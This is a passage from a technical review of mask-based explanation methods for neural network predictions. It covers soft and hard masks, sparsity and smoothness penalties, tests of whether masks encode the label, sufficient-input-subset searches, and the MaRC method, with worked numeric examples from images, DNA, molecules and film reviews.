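| Dog | 4 | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

The mask has removed 90% of the total weight without singling out any part of the image. The network has become much less confident, which would change a training loss based on probabilities, but the top class is still "dog", so the accuracy stays the same. High accuracy under a soft mask is therefore weak evidence that the mask has selected anything.

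Real networks usually add constants, which matter more as the input shrinks, so the equation holds only approximately or not at all. Running a given model with the same weight on every unit is an easy way to check how closely the equation holds.

Weights above 1 can do the opposite by amplifying the input. Suppose a solubility model's output scales in proportion to its input, and it predicts −2 for a compound with a measured value of −3. A mask of 1.5 on every character gives −3, which matches the measurement without showing which characters matter. SMILES2vec contains GRU layers, so its output will not scale this neatly, but its softplus masks can amplify characters, and the training target was probably the measured value.

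### How the penalty affects the weights

Even in a linear model, a soft weight depends on more than the unit's contribution. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ with both inputs at 1, so the prediction is 4. The mask minimises the squared change in the prediction plus λ times the sum of the weights, with each weight between 0 and 1.

| λ | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
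| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 2 contributes a quarter of the prediction in every row, but its weight ranges from 0 to 0.9. The weights never put the units in the wrong order, so a soft mask may still rank units usefully. But the sizes of the weights can't be compared between masks with different penalties, such as those in the three experiments of 2019.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, Fong and Vedaldi's later work on "extremal perturbations" avoids the sensitivity to λ by fixing the total area of the mask in advance. The investigator then has to choose an area instead.

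### From photographs to DNA

Berman and colleagues ran the most informative test of soft masks on sequences. They adapted a method that Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues developed for photographs in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022). That method also trains a mask maker for a frozen classifier.

The mask maker of Stalder and colleagues outputs one mask for each class, with weights between 0 and 1. During training, the correct labels sort these masks into two groups. The target mask m takes, at each pixel, the highest weight from the masks of the classes that are in the picture. The non-target mask n does the same for all other classes. The loss has four parts:

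1. **Classification.** The error of the base model on m · x, compared with the correct labels.
2. **Entropy.** The average of p log p over the classes, where p is the base model's probability for a class on the remainder, (1 − m) · x. This is lowest when the remainder gives every class the same probability.
3. **Area.** The average weight of m, the average weight of n, and a charge if the mask of a correct class is smaller than a set minimum or larger than a set maximum.
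4. **Smoothness.** The average difference between neighbouring weights in m and in n.

The area penalty also discourages intermediate weights. For a mask over ten units, with a minimum area of 20% and a maximum of 50%, the penalty adds up how far the two largest weights fall below 1 and how far the five smallest rise above 0, then divides by ten. A mask of 0.5 everywhere has a penalty of (2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.35. A mask with two 1s, five 0s and three weights of any size has no penalty.

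On photographs, the masks have such sharp edges that Stalder and colleagues call them effectively binary, which they illustrate with example pictures. To test whether each mask is specific to its class, they rounded its values to 0 or 1 at nine thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 and averaged the classifier's results. For pictures containing a car, the classifier's average probability for "car" was 70.5% on the full picture, 62.9% with the car mask and 6.7% with the cat mask. The masks therefore distinguish between classes, and the test also suggests that they still work after rounding.

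They also report that masking hardly affects the classifier's overall performance on these photographs. The F-score, one measure of performance, fell from 74.2 to 72.8 for one network and from 78.2 to 73.2 for another. But they used slightly different thresholds for deciding whether an object was present, because masked pictures produced lower scores for all classes. Without that adjustment, the drop would presumably be larger.

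Berman and colleagues use the same loss, but in one dimension instead of two. Their transformer classifies DNA by superkingdom (4 classes), phylum (55) and genus (1,878). Each sequence has 1,500 letters, which the model processes as 250 tokens of six letters each. A recurrent network with its own embeddings makes the masks directly from the DNA, without using features from the base model.

Berman and colleagues also have to mask the states just before the base model averages them, because the average still includes hidden positions, whose states can contain information from visible positions. The last step is a linear layer, so the scaling argument holds for it, apart from any constants. If this second masking gave every position a weight of 0.73, it would shrink all the class scores and leave their order almost unchanged.

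### The signal in faint tokens

The table gives the accuracy on 103,638 test sequences, averaged over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. In the rounded masks, every weight is 0 or 1. The inverted masks show what the original masks hide.

| Input to the base model | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Soft mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
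| Rounded mask | 76.42% | 52.60% | 40.86% |
| Kept stretches, one at a time | 69.98% | 49.92% | 36.32% |
| Inverted soft mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |
| Hidden stretches, one at a time | 47.13% | 31.68% | 9.58% |
| Guessing | 25% | 1.8% | 0.05% |

Berman and colleagues conclude that the masks show the relevant DNA and hide the irrelevant DNA. Inverting the masks lowers accuracy far more than applying them, even after rounding, which they think makes the masks more extreme and less precise. At the genus level, accuracy is 41% with the tokens the rounded mask keeps and 5% with the tokens it hides.

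But the soft masks hide very little. Their average weight is 0.73, and the low weights are seldom close to 0. About 67.3% of all weights are above 0.5. Even if each of these were exactly 1, the others would have to average 0.17 to produce an overall average of 0.73. Rounding sets the third of the tokens with the lowest weights to 0 and the rest to 1, and the share of wrong superkingdoms rises from 1.6% to 23.6%. Most of this damage probably comes from losing the low-weight tokens, since raising the others to 1 brings them closer to the original input and should do little harm.

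The gaps themselves could be the problem, because the base model never encountered blank embeddings between real ones. Berman and colleagues tested this by extracting the kept stretches, classifying each separately and averaging the results. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the gaps, so the gaps are probably not the main problem. The test isn't conclusive, because a stretch contains only about 51 tokens on average and the model can't use connections between stretches.

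The better explanation seems to be that the base model still uses the faint tokens. This fits the examples of tanh and layer normalisation, where a weight of 0.2 removes far less than 80% of a unit's effect. The masks can still rank the tokens well, as the genus results suggest. But the figure of 98.39% does not show that the highlighted tokens are sufficient for the prediction, and with those tokens alone it falls to 76.42%.

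Even the ranking needs a better control. The rounded mask keeps about two thirds of the sequence and its inverse keeps one third, so some of the gap between them comes from the amount of DNA each keeps. Random masks of the same two sizes would show how much of it does. Average weights also vary with position in the sequence, which Berman and colleagues attribute to how the data were prepared, so the mask maker may partly have learned to favor certain positions regardless of the DNA there.

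Two further controls would need no training. The first would shuffle each mask's weights among the positions. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the soft masks' result would be due to how little they hide. The second would replace the low-weight tokens with random DNA while keeping their weights. If accuracy then fell, the base model must have been using the original low-weight tokens.

The difference from photographs may be that the evidence for a genus is spread over the whole sequence, whereas a car occupies one region that a mask can isolate. If so, no small set of tokens would be enough to identify the genus, and a soft mask would obscure this.

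### A code in the pattern of the mask

A partly masked unit still lets through some of its content. A mask can also reveal information through which units it keeps, even when all its weights are 0 or 1.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a mask maker that processes a whole film review, works out whether it is positive, and then shows only a full stop if it is or only a comma if it isn't. A second network, trained together with the mask maker, learns that a full stop means "positive". The two networks can reach high accuracy with an explanation that contains no evidence from the review.

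Jethani and colleagues prove that a mask can encode the class with one visible unit per input if the input determines the class and there are at least as many units as classes. In their example with handwritten digits, which has 784 pixels per image and ten classes, a single pixel gave 96% accuracy.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define an explanation as encoding the answer if knowing *which* units it selected helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows the values of those units. In the punctuation example, suppose every review contains both a full stop and a comma, and half of the reviews are positive. The probability of "positive" is still 50% after learning that a review contains a full stop, but rises to 100% after learning that the mask selected it.

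A code can also hide an input that matters. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales below 20 °C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales at higher temperatures. A mask maker trained to give small explanations can replace the temperature with 0 on all warm days, and the second network learns that 0 means "warm". The explanation for a warm day then leaves out the temperature, even though the prediction depends on it.

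Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each unit. These random masks contain no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which units are hidden. It then classifies inputs that the mask maker has masked, and its accuracy should be high if the visible units contain real evidence. Some tests based on retraining have a weakness here because they train the evaluator on the mask maker's own outputs, where it would learn to infer the label from the mask.

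| Method | Accuracy with its own second network | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (Chen and colleagues) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, also trains its second network on random masks, so the mask maker and that network can't develop a code between them. On artificial data with an input that works like the café's temperature, REAL-X selected that input every time, compared with 24% to 62% of cases for the other two methods.

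The test can miss explanations built from the predicted label alone. Hsia and colleagues made such explanations by choosing the ten words in a review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. The evaluator classified 83.7% of these correctly, against 92.5% for the original model on full reviews. The researchers count only a drop of more than ten points as detection, so these explanations passed. Words such as "awful" are real evidence about a review, so the evaluator can reasonably use them, but the test does not establish whether the original model did.

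Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the answer, but this guarantee fails if the explanation must be small. Take three coin tosses, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. Suppose an explanation may show only one coin. If it always shows c, the evaluator does no better than chance. If it shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails, the evaluator is right 90% of the time. The second explanation scores higher, although its choice of coin depends on c, which it never shows. Their alternative, STRIPE-X, builds on a measure of how much information the selection adds about the label beyond the visible values. With it, they detected encoding in explanations that language models had produced for film reviews.

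A frozen base model, such as the one in the film-review experiment or the DNA classifier, cannot learn a new code, but it may already respond to certain patterns. A grid of black squares, for example, can look like a crossword. Soft weights allow the mask maker many small adjustments that could trigger such responses. The training method of Stalder and colleagues adds another way for information to get through, because the correct label determines which class's mask the base model receives. If an investigator also uses the correct label to choose the masks for the accuracy test, some of the measured accuracy may come from that choice. Some evidence suggests that the method's masks do follow the classifier. In one picture without a bottle, the mask for "bottle" was large, and the classifier had given that class a probability of over 60%.

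For a frozen model, one could test whether a mask's weights encode the answer by applying the mask made for a bacterial sequence to a viral one. If this moves the prediction towards "bacteria" more than other masks of the same strength do, the pattern of weights must encode part of the answer.

### Random gates and a learned replacement

Hard masks prevent the first leak, but they are difficult to train. A weight that can only be 0 or 1 jumps between them, so the mask maker has no slope to follow when adjusting it. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) solve this with DiffMask, a method that uses random gates.

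For each word, the mask maker outputs a number γ. The computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates the gate z:

s = σ( (log(u / (1 − u)) + γ) / 0.2 )

z = max(0, 1.2 · s − 0.2)

The second line stretches s to the range from −0.2 to 1 and sets everything below 0 to exactly 0. With γ = 0, the draws 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 give gates of 0, 0.12 and 0.86. At this γ, 42% of all draws give exactly 0, and another 35% give a gate above 0.95. The probability of a gate of exactly 0 rises as γ falls, from about 0.5% at γ = 5, roughly where training begins, to about 84% at γ = −2. The gates above 0 change smoothly with γ, so training can use their gradient.

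The penalty counts the gates that are not 0, so a gate at 0.01 adds as much to it as a gate at 1. De Cao and colleagues chose this because even a tiny value above 0 may let information through. If the base model's prediction depends on a word, that word can't keep a low γ either, because it would then be removed completely in many of the draws and the prediction would get worse.

After training, a word's score is the probability that its gate is open. A score of 0.8 means the gate lets at least some of the word through in 80% of draws, which is much clearer than saying the model received the word at 80% of its strength.

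Two other choices in DiffMask address problems from the earlier experiments. It compares the masked prediction with the base model's prediction rather than the correct label. It also limits how far the two predictions may differ and adjusts the penalty λ during training to stay within that limit, so the investigator chooses the limit instead of the penalty.

A closed gate replaces the word with a learned vector b instead of zeros, because De Cao and colleagues doubt that a vector of zeros carries no information. But when they trained the gates and the replacement vectors on a single sentence, the method masked all of the base model's hidden states at every layer. The replacement had adapted to that sentence and could produce the right output by itself. They avoid this by using the same replacement for all examples, which include many different labels.

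In DiffMask, a small network decides whether to mask each word, using only the word's embedding and the base model's states for that word up to a chosen layer. In a toy task, the base model has to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, which is enough to produce the answer "more 8s" but hides the fact that the model counted. DiffMask keeps every digit when it uses only the embeddings. When it also uses the next layer, where the model has compared the digits with the question, it keeps all the 8s and 1s and drops the rest. At early layers, the restriction makes the mask less likely to encode the answer in its choice of words, but it offers less protection at late layers because the states may already contain the answer.

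On a sentiment task, the base model's F-score was 37.9 with the full text and 38.3 with 46.3% of the tokens hidden. The rounded DNA masks hid a smaller share of the tokens but reduced performance much more, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Individual predictions can change even when the F-score stays similar, but training included a limit on the difference. The standard deviation of the scores over five runs was 0.05.

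### Filling the gaps with random values

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2024) instead uses masks that contain only 0s and 1s. In a policy-gradient method, the computer draws masks at random, scores them and makes the successful ones more likely, so it does not need a slope through the mask. De Cao and colleagues had earlier compared their gates with a policy-gradient method on short sentences, training on each sentence separately. Their gates found the smallest sufficient set of words in 33% of sentences, while the policy-gradient method found it in 9%.

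Ellinson and colleagues keep the soft mask and change the replacement value. For every unit, they draw a random value from the data and mix it with the original:

z = m · x + (1 − m) · (random value)

When the replacement value is 0, a unit with a mask value of 0.1 keeps a tenth of its original value, and a network can recover the original by multiplying by 10. When the replacement is random, it makes up 90% of the mixture and obscures the original. If the original and the random value are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the masked unit and the original is m / √(m² + (1 − m)²), where m is the mask value.

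| Weight | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, replacement 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation, random replacement | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

A low weight now removes most of the information. Random values also make the café's code much harder to use, because a hidden temperature looks like an ordinary one. Ellinson and colleagues raise the penalty gradually, in proportion to the square of the training time, so that it doesn't dominate before the networks have learned anything.

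The method is guaranteed to leak nothing only when the masks are hard and their random values fit the visible units. In practice it draws each value separately, which can produce combinations that never occur in the data, such as a freezing day with high sales of iced tea. A network could in principle learn to detect these combinations, but the experiments showed no sign of this, even with strongly correlated inputs. The method also trains its own predictor along with the mask maker, so it would have to be changed to explain a frozen model.

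The experiments cover tables of numbers, handwritten digits and gene activity, where a mixture of two values is still a possible value, but a mixture of "apple" and a random word is not a word. For film reviews, one could combine DiffMask's gates with randomly drawn words and use only fully open or fully closed gates in the final test. Every position would then contain a real, unmixed word, although the sentence would often make no sense. The same approach would work poorly for SMILES, where replacing a bracket or ring digit with a random character usually makes the string invalid.

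## How small and how connected an explanation should be

The fourth premise behind a masking explanation is that a small set of units explains a prediction if those units are enough to preserve it. Suppose a model adds four inputs, each equal to 1, and answers "yes" whenever the total is at least 1. The mask (1, 0, 0, 0) keeps one input whole, and the mask (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) keeps a quarter of each. Both give a total of 1, so both preserve the answer. Which mask counts as smaller depends on the penalty.

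### What each penalty favours

L1, the sum of the weights, can't separate the two masks. L2, the sum of the squares, favours the spread-out one, and entropy favours the concentrated one. With the penalty strengths from the experiments on images, reviews and molecules, the two masks cost:

| Experiment | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | Cheaper mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | Spread |
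| Film reviews | 0 | 1.39 × the penalty's strength | Concentrated |
| Molecules (2017) | 0.000001 | 0.069 | Concentrated |
| Molecules (2019) | 0.0011 | 0.001025 | Spread |

Goh and colleagues added their penalties in 2017 to avoid a completely uniform mask, but in the 2019 version of the experiment, the uniform mask has the lower penalty. The difference is only 7%, and it matters only when choosing between masks that preserve the prediction about equally well.

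L2 also does little to push small weights to zero. Lowering a weight from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the penalty by 0.17, while lowering one from 0.1 to 0 reduces it by only 0.01. The image masks of Phillips and colleagues use L2 alone, so they are likely to keep many small weights.

In the adding model, the spread-out mask is arguably the more accurate explanation because all four inputs contribute equally. The concentrated mask is easier to read, but it singles out one input even though nothing in the model distinguishes it from the other three.

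Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, put fifteen measures through six tests, most of them borrowed from research on inequality of wealth. In the Robin Hood test, taking from a large value and giving to a smaller one must make a list less sparse. L1 fails, since (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) both add up to 9. L2, which they don't test on its own, falls from 35 to 29 and so treats the more even list as smaller. The entropy used for masks rises from 0.94 to 1.06, as it should. (Hurley and Rickard test three other entropy measures, of which one passes and two fail.)

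Another test requires that multiplying every value by the same number leave the sparsity unchanged. This suits comparisons between signals but not masks, because a mask that keeps everything at full strength should get a larger penalty than one that keeps everything at quarter strength. The Gini index, the only measure to pass all six tests, has the same drawback. It gives 0.75 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for any uniform mask, whether the weights are 0.25 or 1. A penalty for masks therefore needs one term for the amount kept and another for how evenly the mask spreads it.

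### Searching for a sufficient subset

With hard masks, the size of an explanation can be the number of units it keeps. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of units that keeps the model's score for its decision at or above a threshold τ when average values replace all other units. They search for such subsets in four steps.

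1. Start with the whole input and hide the unit whose removal lowers the score least. Repeat until every unit is hidden.
2. Bring the units back in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the score reaches τ. These units form the first subset.
3. Hide that subset and search the remaining units for another.
4. Stop when the remaining units no longer reach τ.

The first step continues to the end because the score can dip below τ and recover as more units are removed. Dropping any one unit from the resulting subset would push the score below τ, although a smaller subset may exist.

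The search can return several subsets that share no units. If either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough for a positive prediction, it returns each word as a separate subset, but if the prediction requires both, it returns them together as one. This deals with the review that praises its film twice, where a single small mask could show one passage and hide the other. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate subsets, each enough for the model to predict a high aroma rating.

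Another test used 422 convolutional networks that predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than other methods' explanations did. For one protein examined in detail, the subsets were short runs of neighbouring letters, although the search doesn't favour neighbours. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network relied on connected strokes covering a small part of a "4", while a network without convolutions relied on pixels all over the digit. A subset from one network was usually not enough for the other. How connected an explanation is can therefore reflect how the model works, provided the method doesn't impose it.

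### Fifty pixels out of a thousand

The same search gives much stranger results on CIFAR-10, the photo dataset that Phillips and colleagues used. Carter, Jain and colleagues (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, 2020) found that classifiers could be at least 99% confident from fewer than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 of 1,024. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

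They then kept exactly 5% of each test image, set the rest to the average colour, and measured accuracy for three types of network.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Pixels chosen by the search | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Random pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network, trained on chosen pixels | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network, trained on random pixels | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

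Four people who saw 5% of the pixels recognised 19.2% of the images, compared with about 94% for full images in earlier work. The chosen pixels are enough for the classifier, but a person would learn very little from an explanation made of them.

Carter and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that the scattered pixels are real statistical patterns in the data and not a quirk of one network. That row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search chose pixels that supported the first network's predicted class. Their positions could therefore reveal the class, like the single pixel in Jethani and colleagues' example. The last row avoids this problem because random positions can't reveal the class. Its accuracy of just over 50% shows that even 5% of the pixels contain a good deal of real evidence, though much less than the fourth row suggests.

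The chosen pixels also transfer poorly between networks. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, differing only in its training run, reached 25.8% on the same subsets. A mostly grey image with 50 coloured dots is an out-of-distribution input, and the search looks for dots to which one network still responds correctly. This does not show that the network relied on the same dots in the full photograph.

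On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the image. The subset for a pizza followed the plate and the table, and the one for a traffic light consisted of sky. These explanations are more informative than scattered dots because they suggest a specific weakness, which someone could test with photographs of pizzas on other tables.

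A very small subset may be a sign that the prediction is unreliable. Correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had larger subsets than misclassified ones. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about their mistakes, which should have meant that more pixels were needed to reach the same threshold. Averaging several networks increased both accuracy and subset size, probably because different networks rely on different patterns. Randomly hiding 20% of the pixels during training and testing also increased subset size. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones. If a mask maker's penalty rewards small masks, a lower penalty could therefore reflect a less reliable prediction rather than a better explanation.

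### A question reduced to "did"

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a text input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

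The model still received the intact paragraph along with "did". It may have picked the most likely answer from the paragraph while largely ignoring the question. If so, "did" is a poor explanation of the answer, but its uselessness hints at a real flaw in the model.

The reduced questions had about two words on average. Feng and colleagues gave people the full and reduced versions, then retrained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs and repeated the test. The method of reducing inputs guaranteed that the models' own accuracy stayed the same.

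| People's score | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the odd reductions to overconfidence. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the word "Broncos" was removed first. The paragraph mentions two teams, so the question no longer had a definite answer, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to become less certain when a question stops making sense.

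After retraining, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and accuracy on full inputs was practically unchanged. Retraining on randomly shortened inputs didn't help. But retraining produces a different base model, so it can't improve an explanation of the original one.

A stricter definition of sufficiency would rule out some of these cases. Both the threshold τ and the rule that the answer must stay the same allow confidence to rise. *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023), a method for vision transformers, instead looks for the smallest set of image patches that gives the same probabilities for all classes as the full image. Under that definition, a rise in confidence from 0.78 to 0.91 would count as an error.

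### Shorter prompts and shorter reviews

Later language models also tolerate large cuts to their prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that, on average, 61% of the tokens in a natural prompt could be removed without changing the model's continuation. The last token was by far the most important. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts that contain worked examples and removed an average of 65.3% of the characters while preserving the content of the output. Llama-3.3-70B tolerated cuts of up to 87.3%, whereas the smaller Mistral-Small-24B averaged 44.1%. These models are no longer among the strongest, so the figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports a more modest result, with most models performing as well after 20% of the prompt was removed.

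*Prompt Minimization* (2026) suggests that short equivalents of long prompts may show which information models rely on most. The short prompts show which information is enough, but not necessarily everything a model uses. A large model may need few worked examples because it can already do the task, and it could still use the other examples when they are present.

Even when the remaining words make sense, there may be too few for a person to use. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, trained a model to select a set share of the words in a film review and classify the review from those words alone. They showed the selected words to 110 people, who guessed whether the review was positive. With 10% of the words, people were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for the same number of random words. When shown more of the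 review, people did better with selected words than with random ones, though the benefit of adding words levelled off at around 40% of the review.

This experiment measures how useful an explanation is to a reader, not whether it is faithful to the model. A model might decide from one word. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, "life-affirming" is enough for a positive prediction but doesn't reflect what the reviewer thinks. Showing only that word would be faithful to such a model, and a longer extract would make the model look more careful than it is.

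### Neighbours in a grid, a line and a molecule

None of the size penalties considers where the units are. The masks (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) have the same L1, L2 and entropy, but the first could be a phrase and the second is three separate words. Total variation distinguishes them by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights:

total variation = Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁|

The phrase scores 1 and the separate words score 5. In an image, the sum covers both vertical and horizontal neighbours. Shen and colleagues use this penalty for words, and Phang and colleagues use it for pixels. Phillips and colleagues don't use it in any of their experiments.

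They nevertheless find that their film-review masks highlight phrases such as "right now on HBO", and infer that the base model has learned to use combinations of words. This is possible, but the mask maker is a recurrent network, which passes information from each word to the next and could give neighbouring words similar weights on its own.

When Phang and colleagues trained their mask maker against a changing pool of classifiers instead of one fixed classifier, the masks became more connected and located objects slightly better. But the researchers point out that such a mask shows what *any* classifier might use, so it is less suitable for explaining a particular one.

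A smoothness penalty requires a definition of neighbours, and the order of atoms in a SMILES string is a misleading one. In pyridine, c1ccncc1, atoms 1 and 6 are bonded even though they are at opposite ends of the string, so atoms 6, 1 and 2 are connected just as atoms 2, 3 and 4 are.

| Atoms kept | Mask over the string | Total variation along the string | Total variation over the bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
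| 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 |

Both are chains of three atoms in the same ring, but the second has more than twice the penalty along the string. Keeping the two ring digits as well would reduce the second chain's penalty to 2 but add two characters.

One of Goh and colleagues' masks shows how this could matter. For O=Cc1ccco1, the highest weights are on the capital C, the c after it and the o near the end. The c and the o are five characters apart, but the ring digits show that they are bonded, so the three atoms form a connected chain. A smoothness penalty along the string would have discouraged this mask. This one example is weak evidence, since 8 of the 35 possible sets of three atoms in this molecule are connected and such a set could arise by chance.

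Measuring along the bonds gives the right distance, but requiring the explanation to be connected may still be wrong. Hexanediol, OCCCCCCO, has an OH group at each end, and both make it more soluble. A connected explanation has to leave out one group or include all six carbon atoms in between, which make the molecule less soluble. Total variation over the bonds allows two separate pieces, with a slightly larger penalty for the extra boundary.

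### Spreading weights over neighbours

Brinner and Zarrieß build connectedness into the mask. Their method, MaRC (Mask-based Rationale Creation), optimises a separate mask for every input. They want an explanation to be sufficient, comprehensive and compact, where compact means a few longer passages instead of many single words. They argue that the meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it, so a reader has to see the surrounding words even when there is no "not".

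Let x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · b be the part of the input that the mask keeps, and let x″ = (1 − m) · x + m · b be the part that it hides. MaRC minimises

loss = −L(x′) + L(x″) + α · (average of m)² − β · (average of log s)

where L is usually the logarithm of the model's probability for the class, and s contains a width for each unit. The four terms have different purposes:

- The first rewards a high probability for what the mask keeps.
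- The second rewards a low probability for what it hides. If a review praises its film twice, highlighting only one passage leaves the other in x″, where it still supports the prediction.
- The third limits the total size. Since it depends only on the average weight, it gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) the same penalty, as L1 does.
- The fourth rewards large widths.

The first two terms combine the preservation and deletion games that Fong and Vedaldi had treated separately.

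The widths enter through the formula for the mask. Every unit i has a strength wᵢ and a width sᵢ, and the weight of unit j is

mⱼ = σ( Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−d(i, j)² / sᵢ) )

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two units. Each strength thus spreads over its neighbours in a bell-shaped curve. Suppose "terrible" has a strength of 3, and all other words together contribute −2 at every position. The weights around "terrible" are then

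| Distance from "terrible" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Width 8 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

With the larger width, the word next to "terrible" gets a weight of 0.66 without having any strength of its own, so its weight no longer measures only how much the model relies on it. The optimisation can still reach a small width if a sharp boundary lowers the loss enough. Fong and Vedaldi's masks can't be sharpened this way, because their method enlarges and blurs a coarse mask.

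### From film reviews to photographs

Brinner and Zarrieß use the same basic loss for text and images, but they had to change a good deal around it.

| | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | BERT, a transformer | ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer |
| Unit | Word | Pixel |
| Distance | Number of words | Straight-line distance |
| Replacement | Padding tokens | Black, white and average colour (ResNet-101) or blur (ViT-B/16) |
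| Extra smoothness term | None | Average squared difference between neighbouring weights |
| Random noise during optimisation | Yes | No |

They average the loss for ResNet-101 over the three plain colours. The vision transformer often treated a plain background as evidence for some class, so they used blur there. The extra smoothness term was necessary because an image has many more weights to adjust. (The printed formula for images has the signs of the first two terms reversed, presumably by mistake.)

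The choice of L also changes the size of the explanation. When L used the usual class probability, which depends on how the class compares with all the others, the mask for one animal covered only its head and tail, the parts that set it apart from similar classes. When L depended mostly on the class's own score, the mask also covered parts that several classes share. Both masks are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether the reader wants to know what distinguishes the class from others or what supports it on its own.

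Each mask takes hundreds of runs of the base model, or about one minute for an image and two to three for a review.

### Readable regions and removal scores

Brinner and Zarrieß compared the passages highlighted in film reviews with passages that people had marked. Span overlap counts a passage as found if the highlighted and marked passages overlap by more than half, and the best score is 1. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they kept or removed between 5% and 95% of the words and averaged the change in the prediction.

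| Method | Span overlap | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.079 | Close to 0 | 0.728 |
| MaRC without noise | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.487 |
| MaRC without the size term | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
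| MaRC without the width term | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| MaRC without the term for hidden words | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |

Occlusion hides five tokens at a time and records how far the prediction falls. Shapley sampling adds words in random orders and averages how much each one changes the prediction. This procedure closely resembles the removal test, so Brinner and Zarrieß are not surprised that Shapley sampling scores so well.

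MaRC finds the most human-like passages, although an overlap of 0.163 is still low. Its settings were chosen by how coherent the masks looked on other reviews, so the result partly reflects that tuning. The settings for occlusion and LIME favoured longer passages too, which makes the comparison fairer.

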